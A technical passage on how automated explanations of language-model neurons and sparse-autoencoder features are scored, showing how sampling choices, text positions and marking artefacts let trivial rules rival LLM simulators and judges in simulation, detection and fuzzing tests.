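Guided sampling matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about 13 to 15 times fewer images. *Beyond Top Activations* also introduces a way of combining noisy ratings, separate from sampling, that needs about a third as many ratings per image. Together, the two methods cut the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

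The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The supplement divides 2,048 neurons by SigLIP's AUC at detecting their concepts and gives the average error in the estimated correlation with 180 images per neuron:

| SigLIP's AUC | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 0.271 | 0.268 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 0.408 | 0.351 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 0.447 | 0.299 |
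| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 0.513 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 to 1 | 1,059 | 0.677 | 0.089 |

The error falls by a factor of more than seven for the neurons whose concepts SigLIP detects best, but hardly changes for those whose concepts it detects barely better than chance. Poor guidance seems to remove most of the benefit without making the estimate worse, probably because the method still draws strongly activating images more often.

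The researchers also tested a version that uses only the activations. Each image's chance of selection is proportional to the squared distance of its activation from the average, again with a 20% uniform share. This version was clearly better than uniform sampling, though not as good as using SigLIP. Like a top-and-random sample, it combines strong activations with random items, but the researchers know each image's chance of selection and correct for it.

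Scoring over the whole activation range may also change which explanation methods look best. The main study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models. The method from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, limited here to one concept per neuron, had an average correlation of 0.21, and the other four had between 0.10 and 0.15. Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because those two methods focus on strongly activating images, which makes their explanations too specific. They also note that the highest-scoring method was the only one optimised for the full range.

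That comparison is weaker evidence than the sampling tests. SigLIP helped produce the winning explanations, guided the choice of images and supplied the priors that the researchers used when combining the ratings. When they used a prior that did not come from SigLIP, the winner's lead over CLIP-Dissect, which had the next-highest average, was not statistically significant for either model.

### Adapting the method to sparse text features

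The product rule can miss false alarms when a feature is sparse. On a silent token, the activation is almost exactly average, so *ā* is close to zero. For the "stop" feature, the product is about 1 on a hit but only about 0.0001 on a false alarm. Each hit is therefore about 10,000 times as likely to be drawn as each false alarm, and 180 draws would usually include no false alarms. False alarms lower the true correlation by increasing the spread of the predictions, which is in the denominator, but the sample would show almost none of that spread.

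A stratified sample can include them if a cheap search finds texts to which the explanation might apply. For "stop", a program can divide the corpus into three groups. A researcher then draws some tokens from each, and the simulator reads each token in its context:

| Group | Tokens in the corpus | Tokens sampled | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active tokens | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Silent "stop" tokens | 900 | 45 | 20 |
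| All other tokens | 999,000 | 45 | 22,200 |

The broad explanation picks out all 95 tokens in the first two groups, which represent 100 hits and 900 false alarms, so its weighted score is 0.32. If the narrow explanation picks out 25 of the 50 active tokens and nothing else, its weighted score is 0.71. Both weighted scores match the corpus scores and so rank the explanations correctly, even though the sample has only 140 scored tokens.

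This works because the program can find almost every token that the explanations might pick out. If the simulator picked out just one of the 45 tokens sampled from the third group, that token would represent 22,200 false alarms, and the broad explanation's score would fall to about 0.07. An explanation such as "a sarcastic tone" is much harder to search for, so its third group could contain many false alarms. A researcher would need a better search, perhaps guided by a small language model, or a much larger sample from that group.

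## How much can a simulation score reach without the explanation?

In a top-and-random sample, predictions can get a positive score even if they are the same for every token within a text. The unit is much more active in the top texts than in the random ones, so predictions that are higher throughout the top texts will correlate with the real activations. If the unit stays active throughout its top texts, these flat predictions can score about 0.9. A rule based only on how the sample was built can produce them without the explanation, if there is some way to tell which texts are the top ones.

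### A reversal in Pythia-70M

In 2023, researchers tested an early SAE they had trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The researchers scored the SAE's features with OpenAI's method, using GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator. They compared the features with several other sets of units, including the neuron basis, which treats each entry of the vector as a unit.

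| Texts in the scoring set | Average score of the SAE features |
|---|---|
| Five top-activating and five random | No higher than the neuron basis |
| The five top-activating texts only | Higher than the neuron basis |
| The five random texts only | Higher than the neuron basis |

The features could score higher on both halves of the sample without scoring higher on the whole because a pooled correlation also depends on the difference between the halves. Some entries of the residual stream stayed highly active across an entire text, a few of them in texts that consisted largely of numbers. GPT-4 explained those few with phrases such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists". Such a phrase let the simulator predict high activity in the number-heavy texts and low activity in the others, which matched the broad pattern of the mixed sample. The simulator could not predict which tokens within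 a text had higher activations than their neighbours, so its predictions helped little on either half alone.

SAE features tend to have less of this broad pattern. One feature, from an SAE on another part of the same model, activated at about 5.5, 3.7 and 4.9 on the symbols £, € and $ in a list of prices, and at zero on the tokens between them. To score well on this feature, a simulator has to identify the tokens that activate it.

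The choice of texts probably added to the effect. The researchers selected top texts by their average activation, which favours texts with steady activity over texts with a single sharp peak. They also kept random texts only if the unit's activation varied within them. For a sparse feature, a random text that passes this filter may well share its subject with the top texts, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart and lowers the mixed score.

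The reversal did not recur in the group's later paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which scored 150 features per method. The SAE features clearly beat the neuron basis on top-and-random scores, though the advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the last one. The neuron basis did no better than random directions. The later comparison used newly trained SAEs and set negative activations in the neuron basis to zero, and either change could partly explain the different result.

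Cunningham and colleagues also computed scores on random texts alone, to check whether mixing high- and low-activation texts had made activations too easy to identify. These scores were much lower, but the SAE features still led, especially in the early layers. Using only random texts doesn't fully remove the problem, because if one text is full of numbers and the other four are not, predictions that are flat within each text can still score well. A more direct check is to calculate how much of a score comes from differences between texts.

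### Splitting the score into two parts

Chen gives a formula that does this for any pooled correlation. Each real activation equals the average of its sequence plus the token's distance from that average, and the same is true of each simulated value. Within a sequence, the distances sum to zero. When the real and simulated values are multiplied and summed, every product of a distance and a sequence average therefore cancels, which leaves one sum for variation within sequences and another for variation between them. Dividing by the usual denominator gives

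$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w + \eta\,\hat\eta\;r_b$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r_w* | Correlation between the real and simulated distances from the sequence averages, over all tokens |
| *r_b* | Correlation between the real and simulated sequence averages, weighted by sequence length |
| η² | Share of the real activations' variance that lies between sequences |
| η̂² | Share of the simulated values' variance that lies between sequences |

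Statisticians call η the correlation ratio. If sequence *s* has *n_s* tokens and an average activation of *ā_s*, then

$$\eta^2 = \frac{1}{N\,\mathrm{Var}(a)}\sum_s n_s(\bar a_s-\bar a)^2$$

where *N* is the total number of tokens, and *ā* and Var(*a*) are the average and variance of the activations over all of them.

The ferry sentence scored 0.86 alone, and adding a second sentence with zeros in both rows raised the score to 0.88. The real averages of the two sentences are 1.5 and 0, and the simulated averages are 2.5 and 0. The within-sequence correlation, *r_w*, is still 0.86, because the second sentence has no variation of its own. The correlation of the averages, *r_b*, is 1, because any two points lie on a straight line. With η at 0.36 and η̂ at 0.46, the formula's first term is 0.72 and its second is 0.16. The score rose because it now also counts the simulator's correct prediction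 of less activity in the second sentence, which had none.

### What flat predictions can score

If predictions are constant within each sequence, all their variance is between sequences, so η̂ is 1, the first term disappears and the score is *r_b*η. The score can't exceed η, and it reaches η when the predictions match the true sequence averages, up to a change of scale. This limit applies to every explanation-free rule that uses only which sequence a token belongs to.

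The limit depends strongly on how steadily the unit is active. Take a scoring set with equal numbers of top and random sequences, and a dense unit whose average activation is 8 in the top sequences and 0 in the random ones. Its variance within each sequence is 4. (Some of its activations must be negative, as they can be in the residual stream.) The overall average is 4, so each sequence average is 4 away from it and the variance between sequences is 16:

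$$\eta_{\text{dense}} = \sqrt{\frac{16}{16+4}} = 0.89$$

A sparse unit has an activation of 10 on one token in each 64-token top sequence and zero on every other token. Its sequence averages are 10/64 = 0.156 and 0, each 0.078 away from the overall average, so the variance between sequences is 0.0061. The variance within sequences is 0.769:

$$\eta_{\text{sparse}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0061}{0.0061+0.769}} = 0.09$$

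The opposite kind of prediction would have the right differences between tokens within every sequence but the same average for all sequences. Its η̂ is 0 and its *r_w* is 1, so it scores √(1 − η²):

| Predictions | Dense unit | Sparse unit |
|---|---|---|
| Right average for each sequence, flat within it | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Right differences within each sequence, same average everywhere | 0.45 | 1.00 |

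On the dense unit, a simulator that tracks every rise and fall in activation within the texts scores half as much as one that predicts a flat value for each text. On the sparse unit, the flat predictions score close to zero.

Many units lie between these cases. If all active tokens have the same activation and are spread evenly over the top sequences, η is √(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of all tokens in the scoring set that are active. For example, η is 0.29 with ten active tokens in each 64-token top sequence and 0.58 with 32.

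A simulator can also combine a little skill at the token level with a large difference between sequences. Suppose its *r_w* on the dense unit is 0.3, and its predictions have a standard deviation of 1 within each sequence and the same average in all of them. It scores 0.13. Adding 2 to every prediction in the top sequences raises the score to 0.73, although the predictions within each sequence are no better. Chen shows that as such a shift grows, the score approaches the score the shift would get by itself. A very large shift would therefore lower the score of a simulator that was already above η.

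### A rule that beats GPT-4's simulator

Chen applied this analysis in an October 2026 preprint to 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, using the explanations, texts and simulations that Bills and colleagues had released. These are the average pooled correlations:

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| True average activation of each sequence (η) | 0.288 |
| 1 on the first five sequences, 0 on the others | 0.227 |
| GPT-4's simulator, using the explanation | 0.160 |

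The first predictor marks the limit for flat predictions, but no one could use it in practice because it requires the true activations. The second requires only the order of the sequences in OpenAI's files, which list each neuron's five top-activating sequences first. It scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, and a researcher who tries enough rules will find one that does well by luck. That risk seems small here because the rule has no parameters to adjust and follows directly from how OpenAI built the sets.

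The rule shows that a score of 0.2 on such a sample is not enough to establish any skill at predicting tokens. GPT-4's simulator did not have the order of the sequences, so it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-4 used this shortcut. Its average *r_w* was 0.143, so its predictions followed the activations within texts to some extent, and not all of its score came from differences between sequences.

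An η of 0.288 is roughly what a unit would have if it were equally active on ten tokens in each top sequence. A typical SAE feature is active on far fewer tokens out of 64, so the problem is probably worse for GPT-2's neurons than for SAE features scored on texts of the same length.

Predicting which texts activate a unit is part of an explanation's purpose, so it is reasonable to give the between-sequence part some weight. A phrase that separates texts about cricket from other texts, for example, is informative. But this separation is much easier on a top-and-random sample than on a corpus. The random texts are usually about other subjects, so even a vague description of the top texts' subject may be enough. The within-sequence part is a better guide when the explanation claims to identify particular words.

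### Where Jev's lead over GPT-4 comes from

The decomposition can also change how a comparison between two simulators looks. Chen gave the same explanations and sequences to Jev, the commercial model that chooses among ordered levels:

| Measure | GPT-4 | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation, *r* | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Within-sequence correlation, *r_w* | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| Correlation of sequence averages, *r_b* | 0.270 | 0.322 |
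| Correlation ratio of the predictions, η̂ | 0.296 | 0.393 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.083 | 0.074 |

Jev's pooled score was higher on 256 of the 400 neurons. Chen chose the main test before the full run, after a pilot on 40 neurons, and Jev still led when those 40 were left out. This is good evidence that the lead in pooled correlation is real.

However, the between-sequence term accounts for 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4, and the within-sequence term for only 0.010. This split is also post hoc. Jev varied its predictions more from one sequence to the next than GPT-4 did, which raises the score on a top-and-random sample. Jev was also slightly better within sequences, but by much less than the pooled scores suggest.

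Rank correlation gives a different result again. GPT-4's average Spearman correlation was 0.009 higher than Jev's, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Jev had four levels to choose from instead of ten, GPT-4's lead was significant. Both simulators had very low Spearman scores, perhaps because GPT-2's neuron activations are almost never exactly zero, and a short explanation gives little information about how to rank hundreds of barely active tokens.

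Jev's access to the whole sequence explains little of its lead over GPT-4, which had to predict each token from the text up to that point. When Chen limited Jev to the preceding text on 100 neurons, its score fell only from 0.185 to 0.182.

Other doubts are harder to settle because Jev is closed. TypeSafe announced it on 15 September 2026, according to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), but has not disclosed Jev's architecture or training data. The training data may therefore have included OpenAI's release, which had been public since 2023. Jev's good results here are consistent with an independent test, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), in which it beat an open 27-billion-parameter model on 27 of 37 datasets for tasks such as classification and moderation. But outsiders can't inspect Jev or reproduce its output exactly. In tests for *Prism-1* (2026), its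 answer to an identical question changed in 1.3% of cases.

### Shuffled explanations

A simulator might guess from the texts alone which tokens are likely to activate a unit. To test for this, Chen gave Jev each neuron's texts with another neuron's explanation. Jev's average score dropped from 0.197 to 0.017, so almost all of its score, including the part from differences between sequences, depended on having the right explanation.

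The shuffled control tests whether the simulator used the explanation, whereas the explanation-free rules measure what score is possible without one. Jev clearly used the explanations of the 400 neurons but still scored below the rule that marks the first five sequences. Its score therefore looks much better to someone who sees only the shuffled control than to someone who sees only the rule.

*Jumping Ahead* (2024) uses a third kind of baseline, in which explanations are written for random units. Gemini Flash explained and simulated the features of an SAE with random weights. These features scored much lower than those of trained SAEs, but their average score was clearly above zero. This is not surprising, because a random feature is still most active on some texts, and a description of those texts can be partly right. The baseline is useful for judging an SAE, but it doesn't show what a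 simulator could score without an explanation.

### Texts cut around the peak

A token's position can also predict its activation. If a pipeline cuts every text so that the unit's strongest activation is in the middle, a rule can predict 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere. Chen tried this on the 17-token snippets that Neuronpedia stores for SAE features of GPT-2 small. Across 500 randomly chosen features, 91.3% of the activating snippets had their peak on the centre token, and the rule scored 0.732 on average.

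The rule's score has an exact formula. With *c* for the share of tokens that are centre tokens, μ_c and μ_o for the average activation on centre tokens and on other tokens, and σ_a for the standard deviation of all activations,

$$r = \frac{(\mu_c-\mu_o)\sqrt{c\,(1-c)}}{\sigma_a}$$

None of these quantities depends on the explanation. A feature typically has 20 activating snippets and five silent ones. If each activating snippet had one active token, at the centre and equally strong in every snippet, the rule would score 0.89. It scores lower on real features because their peaks differ in size and neighbouring tokens are often active too.

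Simulators that used the explanation scored lower than the centre rule. On the 49 features for which Chen also built other texts, the rule scored 0.720, Jev scored 0.478, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used with OpenAI's original read-out, scored 0.386, all on the same snippets. Neuronpedia stores these snippets for fuzzing, where they contain further cues, and not for simulation, so this result doesn't discredit published simulation scores. It does mean that a simulation study should not reuse the snippets.

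Newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma-2-2B features use 127-token texts in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule scores 0.003 on them. EleutherAI's scoring software, delphi, does not centre its texts by default either. But in the version Chen tested, the centring setting is reversed, so choosing "False" centres the texts. A fixed-position rule then scores 0.466, which means that a researcher who switched centring off to avoid the positional cue would have introduced it.

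Joining snippets into longer passages does not help. Chen combined them in groups of four and measured the activations again. The activations now peaked at the centre of each snippet, and a rule that marked those positions scored 0.496, compared with 0.476 for Jev.

A model trained on such snippets can also do well without explanations. Chen trained a small text encoder on snippets from 360 features to predict which tokens were active, then tested it on 100 other features. It scored 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them. The position cue may not account for all of the score without explanations, because the encoder still read the text and could have learned which kinds of words tend to activate features. But when Chen tested the version trained with explanations on texts without the position cue, its score fell to 0.193.

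In another test, the encoder trained with explanations kept only 12% of its score when the explanation was blank. Chen had decided beforehand that keeping at least half would count as relying on a shortcut, so the encoder did not meet that criterion. The criterion may have been poor, since the encoder was never trained on blank explanations and might have failed only because the input was unfamiliar.

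### Moving the peak to a random position

To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text and placed the peak at a random position in each. Each feature had five windows around tokens that activated it and five random windows. The activating windows did not have to come from the top of the activation range. These are the average scores over 49 features:

| Predictor | Score |
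|---|---|
| Centre rule | 0.003 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| True average activation of each window (η) | 0.166 |
| Best position for each feature separately | 0.171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, real explanation | 0.194 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Jev, real explanation | 0.331 |

Jev now scores well above every rule, and most of its score comes from differences within windows (about 0.285) rather than between them (0.045). This result is much stronger evidence of token-level skill than its higher score of 0.478 on the centred snippets. Jev also could not have memorised these activations from public data, because Chen computed them for the study.

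Llama-3.1-8B also used the explanations, since its score fell to almost nothing when they were shuffled. Its score with the correct explanations was not clearly better than that of the best position for each feature, but shuffling is the more informative control for Llama. Chen chose the best positions using the true activations, and with so few windows, a position can score well by chance. For example, if each of the five activating windows has one equally active token, a rule that marks the same position in all ten windows scores 0.13 by matching just one of those tokens.

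Building such windows can introduce a new position cue. GPT-2 small produces unusually large internal values at the first token of its input, and the SAE had been trained on texts that began with a special marker. When Chen recomputed the activations on the stored snippets without the marker, the first real token typically received 84% of the total activation. The recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's values, compared with 0.978 when the marker was included. A rule that always predicts activation on the first token would probably score very well on windows made without the marker.

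### Do the cues change which features score highest?

If the position cue raised every feature's score by the same amount, comparisons between features would still be valid. Chen tested this on the 49 features, using Jev's scores on the centred snippets and on the random-offset windows. By a criterion set in advance, the cue does harm if the snippet scores follow the centre rule's scores more closely than they follow the window scores, by a statistically significant margin.

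The test did not show harm from the cue. Jev's snippet scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.512 with the centre rule, but this need not mean that Jev exploited the cue, since features with one sharp peak may be easier to explain. The snippet scores had a correlation of 0.732 with the window scores, and 0.710 after adjusting for the centre rule. Features that scored well on one set therefore mostly scored well on the other.

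Jev scored lower on the windows for 44 of the 49 features, and its average fell from 0.478 to 0.331. This comparison is post hoc, and the cue may not explain the whole drop, because the windows are longer than the snippets and contain a larger share of random text. Still, average scores from two pipelines can differ by about 0.15 with the same explanations and simulator. Comparing an SAE scored on centred snippets with another scored on ordinary windows could therefore be misleading, even if each pipeline ranks its own features sensibly.

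The evidence that rankings are preserved is also fairly weak. It comes from one simulator and one SAE, and a separate test of whether the cue changes which of a feature's rival explanations scores best was too noisy to be conclusive. Chen later tried the harm criterion on artificial scores that mixed the centre rule's ranking with the window ranking. The criterion was first met when the centre rule had a weight of 0.6, and was met consistently only from 0.7, so it would probably miss a moderate distortion.

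## How do the silent examples affect yes-or-no tests of an explanation?

In detection and fuzzing, a judge gives yes-or-no answers, so the size of an activation no longer affects the score. The texts that the judge has to reject matter much more. If those texts are chosen at random, they usually look so unlike the active texts that an explanation far broader than the feature can get a nearly perfect score.

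### How detection and fuzzing work

In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a few texts, then predicts which texts activate the feature. EleutherAI introduced the test in 2024 with the set described earlier, which had 50 active texts drawn evenly from the activation deciles and 20 random silent texts. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 active and 100 silent texts.

Each fuzzing item is a text with some tokens marked, and the question is whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For a feature explained as "words for public transport", a correct item would have marks on "ferry" and "train" in the ferry sentence, and an incorrect one might have them on "left" and "the". In EleutherAI's version, all 70 texts activate the feature. Fifty have marks on active tokens, and the other 20 on randomly chosen silent tokens. In the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, the incorrect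 items are silent texts with marks added.

Both tests are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct items the judge accepts and the share of incorrect items it rejects. A judge that accepts everything is right on 50 of EleutherAI's 70 items (71%), but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5.

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. If an explanation gives the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature, it can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. An explanation with the right contexts but the wrong tokens can still pass detection, because the judge doesn't have to locate the activation.

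A low score can also result from the judge model's errors. EleutherAI found that its judge largely failed to reject incorrectly marked texts, even though the marks were on random tokens, and suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

### Why these tests replaced simulation

Cost was one reason. Paulo and colleagues estimated the price of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
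|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper kind of simulation needs the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens in its prompt, and the providers of leading closed models did not offer these. Without them, simulation cost about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Prices have since changed, but the difference in token counts remains.

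The other reason was that simulation is lenient towards broad explanations. Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should separate active from silent texts, and that silent texts make up more than 99.99% of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature. They also say that researchers traditionally simulate only activating texts. That last claim is overstated, since half of the texts in OpenAI's top-and-random samples were random, but those samples did contain very few silent texts.

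Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and agree with human ratings about as well. People rated how well 81 explanations described about 700 texts, on a scale from "not related" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But the top rating makes sense only for a text that activates the feature, so this comparison probably provides little evidence about false alarms.

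The new tests, detection and fuzzing, share much of simulation's weakness in catching false alarms. EleutherAI acknowledges that they also favour recall, and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision.

### Random texts rarely contain near misses

A near miss is a silent text that closely resembles the active ones. For the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a sentence about a bus stop is a near miss. In the earlier corpus of a million tokens, the feature was silent on 900 uses of "stop". If the texts are 32 tokens long and these uses are spread evenly, about 3% of silent texts contain one of them.

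Suppose a detection test uses 20 random silent texts, and the judge applies each explanation perfectly. In about 56% of such tests, no silent text contains "stop", so the broad explanation, "the word *stop*", scores 1.00. It averages 0.99 across all such tests, even though nine out of ten texts in the corpus that contain "stop" are silent. The narrow explanation, "*stop* after *don't*", scores 0.75 because it misses half of the active texts, although it has no false alarms.

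Adding near misses changes the result. If *h* is the share of silent texts that contain "stop", the broad explanation scores 1 − *h*/2:

| Silent texts that contain "stop" | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (random texts) | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy corrects for the number of silent texts, but not for how hard they are to reject. A researcher could therefore rank either explanation higher by changing only the kind of silent text.

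A related test shows the same effect. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asks people and language models to find an intruder, the one text in a group that does not belong. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the intruder did not activate the feature and the other texts came from the highest activation deciles, people found the intruder 78% of the time on average. In another version, the intruder activated the feature, but at a different strength from the others. Accuracy was close to chance when the intruder came from a neighbouring decile. It rose with the distance between deciles but stayed below the accuracy for silent intruders.

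EleutherAI tried to find near misses by looking for features whose directions in the model's internal space are similar to the tested feature's. Texts that activate one of these neighbours often resemble texts that activate the tested feature. The method suits large SAEs, which tend to split a broad concept into several narrower features. One might respond to "don't stop" and another to bus stops. But neighbouring features can also activate on the same text, so a researcher has to check that the tested feature is silent there. EleutherAI did not fully account for this and left the results in an appendix.

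It also suggested replacing active tokens with synonyms that do not activate the feature. Asking a language model to write near misses is less promising, because EleutherAI found that models are not good at writing text that almost contains a concept.

But a test should also include random texts, not just near misses. If every silent text contains "stop", the explanations "the word *stop*" and "any text at all" both score 0.50. Random texts distinguish them, because the first explanation wrongly accepts about 3% of these texts and the second accepts all of them. Reporting a false-alarm rate for each kind of silent text would preserve the information from both.

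### What a score of 0.71 means in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a form of detection to compare SAEs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the details of the scoring set, which has 14 windows of 21 tokens each:

| Source of the windows | Number |
|---|---|
| The feature's highest activations | 2 |
| Other activations, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen | 2 |
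| Random text | 10 |

A window counts as active if its highest activation exceeds 1% of the highest activation in the feature's top windows. The judge reads the explanation and the 14 unmarked windows, then lists the ones it predicts are active. The score is ordinary accuracy, the share of the 14 answers that are right.

If all ten random windows are silent, a judge who always answers "silent" scores 10/14, or 0.71. The usable part of the scale is therefore much narrower than it looks:

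| Judge's answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Silent" every time | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Finds the two top windows only | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Finds all four active windows, with one false alarm | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| "Active" every time | 0.29 | 0.50 |

An explanation can score 0.86 even if it misses half of the active windows. The broad "stop" explanation would score higher, because ten random windows contain no silent "stop" about 83% of the time, in which case the explanation gets a perfect score.

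The score for always answering "silent" also depends on how dense the features are. SAEBench includes SAEs with about 65,000 features, of which 20 to 1,000 are active per token. If active tokens were independent of one another, an average feature would be active in 0.6% of random windows with 20 active features per token, and in 28% with 1,000. Always answering "silent" would then score about 0.71 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. In real text, active tokens tend to cluster, so the two scores probably differ by less. Karvonen and colleagues find that sparser SAEs often do better on interpretability, and part of that advantage could come from judges answering "silent" when in doubt.

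Descriptions of the score can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues call it the "average precision" of the judge's predictions, but their formula computes accuracy. A judge who always answers "silent" has an accuracy of 0.71, but its precision is undefined because it never predicts that a window is active. "Average precision" is also the standard name for a different measure, a way of computing the area under a precision-recall curve.

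*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a different mix, with two top windows, ten others chosen by activation strength and only two random ones. It says this follows SAEBench's defaults, so the last two counts may be swapped. If they are correct, always answering "active" would score at least 12/14, or 0.86, and the paper's scores would not be comparable with those from the usual mix.

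### Marks that give away the answer

Silent examples can also be too easy because of how a program builds them. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Active snippets are cut around an activation peak, so their marks almost always include the centre token, while the marks in silent snippets almost never do.

A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language-model judges, which read the explanations, averaged 0.838 on the same items. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.812.

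Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code, assuming which version had produced the runs. That version resets its random number generator before marking the silent texts, so the marks fall in the same places each time. If the marks were instead spread at random, the rule would score 0.880. A silent snippet has an average of 3.6 marks on 17 tokens, so about 21% of these snippets would have a mark on the centre by chance, and the rule would wrongly accept them. The rule's average would still be above the judges', but it would score higher than they did on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a statistically significant lead.

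A rule based only on the number of marks, not their positions, avoids this uncertainty. The program uses a looser count of active tokens when it marks silent texts, so silent texts have more marks than active ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the number used in silent texts scores 0.969. On 27 newer runs for Gemma-2-2B features, it scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the judges.

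Chen found a similar problem in the 2026 version of EleutherAI's delphi software. With default settings, it marks the same position in every silent text, and a rule that rejects every text with a mark there scores 0.978 on items built with that code. SAEBench does not have this problem because the texts given to its judge have no marks.

The judges may not have used any of these cues. On the first 50 features, Chen looked at the 16 items for which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Three judges each accepted nine or ten of the 11 active snippets whose centre was unmarked, and rejected all five silent snippets whose centre was marked. This gives no sign that they followed the centre cue, though 16 items is very little evidence. It is harder to rule out that they relied on the number of marks, because they tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better. That could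 also happen if features with a single sharp peak are easier for both the judges and the rule.

Chen's proposed remedy is to give silent texts the same pattern of marks as active ones. For each silent text, the program could copy the marks from a randomly chosen active text of the same length. The reasoning uses a limit on what any rule can score from the marks alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

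TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between active and silent texts in the probability of having any one kind of marking, such as "centre marked" or "more than three marks". If marks are distributed the same way in both groups, TV is 0 and no rule based only on the pattern of marks can do better than 0.5 on average. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test such items. The remedy also would not produce near misses, since the copied marks could fall on words such as "the" that almost any explanation would exclude.

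### Texts written to fit the explanation

A researcher can ask a language model to write texts that fit an explanation and then check whether they activate the feature, instead of looking for silent texts on which the explanation might fail. Huang and colleagues used such texts in their audit of GPT-4's explanations. EleutherAI also tested 300 explanations of GPT-2 features this way, with ten texts for each. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts did not activate the feature, perhaps because the explanation left out necessary context or the model wrote poor examples.

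Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine this test with three others:

| Measure | Material | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts written to fit the explanation, and random natural texts | How well activations separate the two groups |
| Responsiveness | Natural texts chosen at several activation levels | How well activations separate texts that express the concept from texts that do not |
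| Purity | The same natural texts | Whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that express the concept |
| Faithfulness | Text generated while the researchers change the unit's activation | How far the changes make the model write about the concept |

For Responsiveness and Purity, a language model rates each text as clearly, partly or not at all expressing the concept, and the researchers drop the "partly" cases. Clarity and Responsiveness both use

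$$G = |\,2\,\text{AUC} - 1\,|$$

where AUC is the probability that a text expressing the concept has a higher activation than one that does not. The score is 0 if activations do not separate the groups and 1 if they separate them perfectly. For a sparse feature that is silent on all the random texts, Clarity is simply the share of written texts that activate it, provided that ties count as half. The formula printed in *FADE* gives ties no credit, which would distort the scores of features that are zero on most texts.

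*FADE* reports a real case like the "stop" example, a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but whose explanation is just "belt". Its Clarity is low because texts written about belts do not reliably activate it, which reveals the error in the explanation. Its Responsiveness and Purity are still high, probably because the natural texts included few other uses of "belt".

Silent examples cannot show that an explanation is too narrow. Suppose the explanation "*stop* after *don't*" covers only half of a feature's activations. Every text that a model writes to fit the explanation will still activate the feature, so Clarity will be perfect. Finding the missed activations requires texts selected because they activate the feature.

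Purity uses such texts. It is the unit's average precision as a detector of the concept, which is closer to the explanation's recall than to its precision. One feature in *FADE* responds strongly to "each" but has low Purity because it also responds to many unrelated words that the explanation does not cover.

Puri and colleagues also tested whether a high simulation score protects against this error. Among published explanations of units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher Clarity and Responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower Purity. Selecting explanations by simulation score therefore did not remove the ones that leave out much of what a unit responds to. The researchers' own explanations had slightly lower Clarity than the published ones but much higher Responsiveness and Purity. They attribute this difference to the published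 explanations coming from a model trained to produce high simulation scores.

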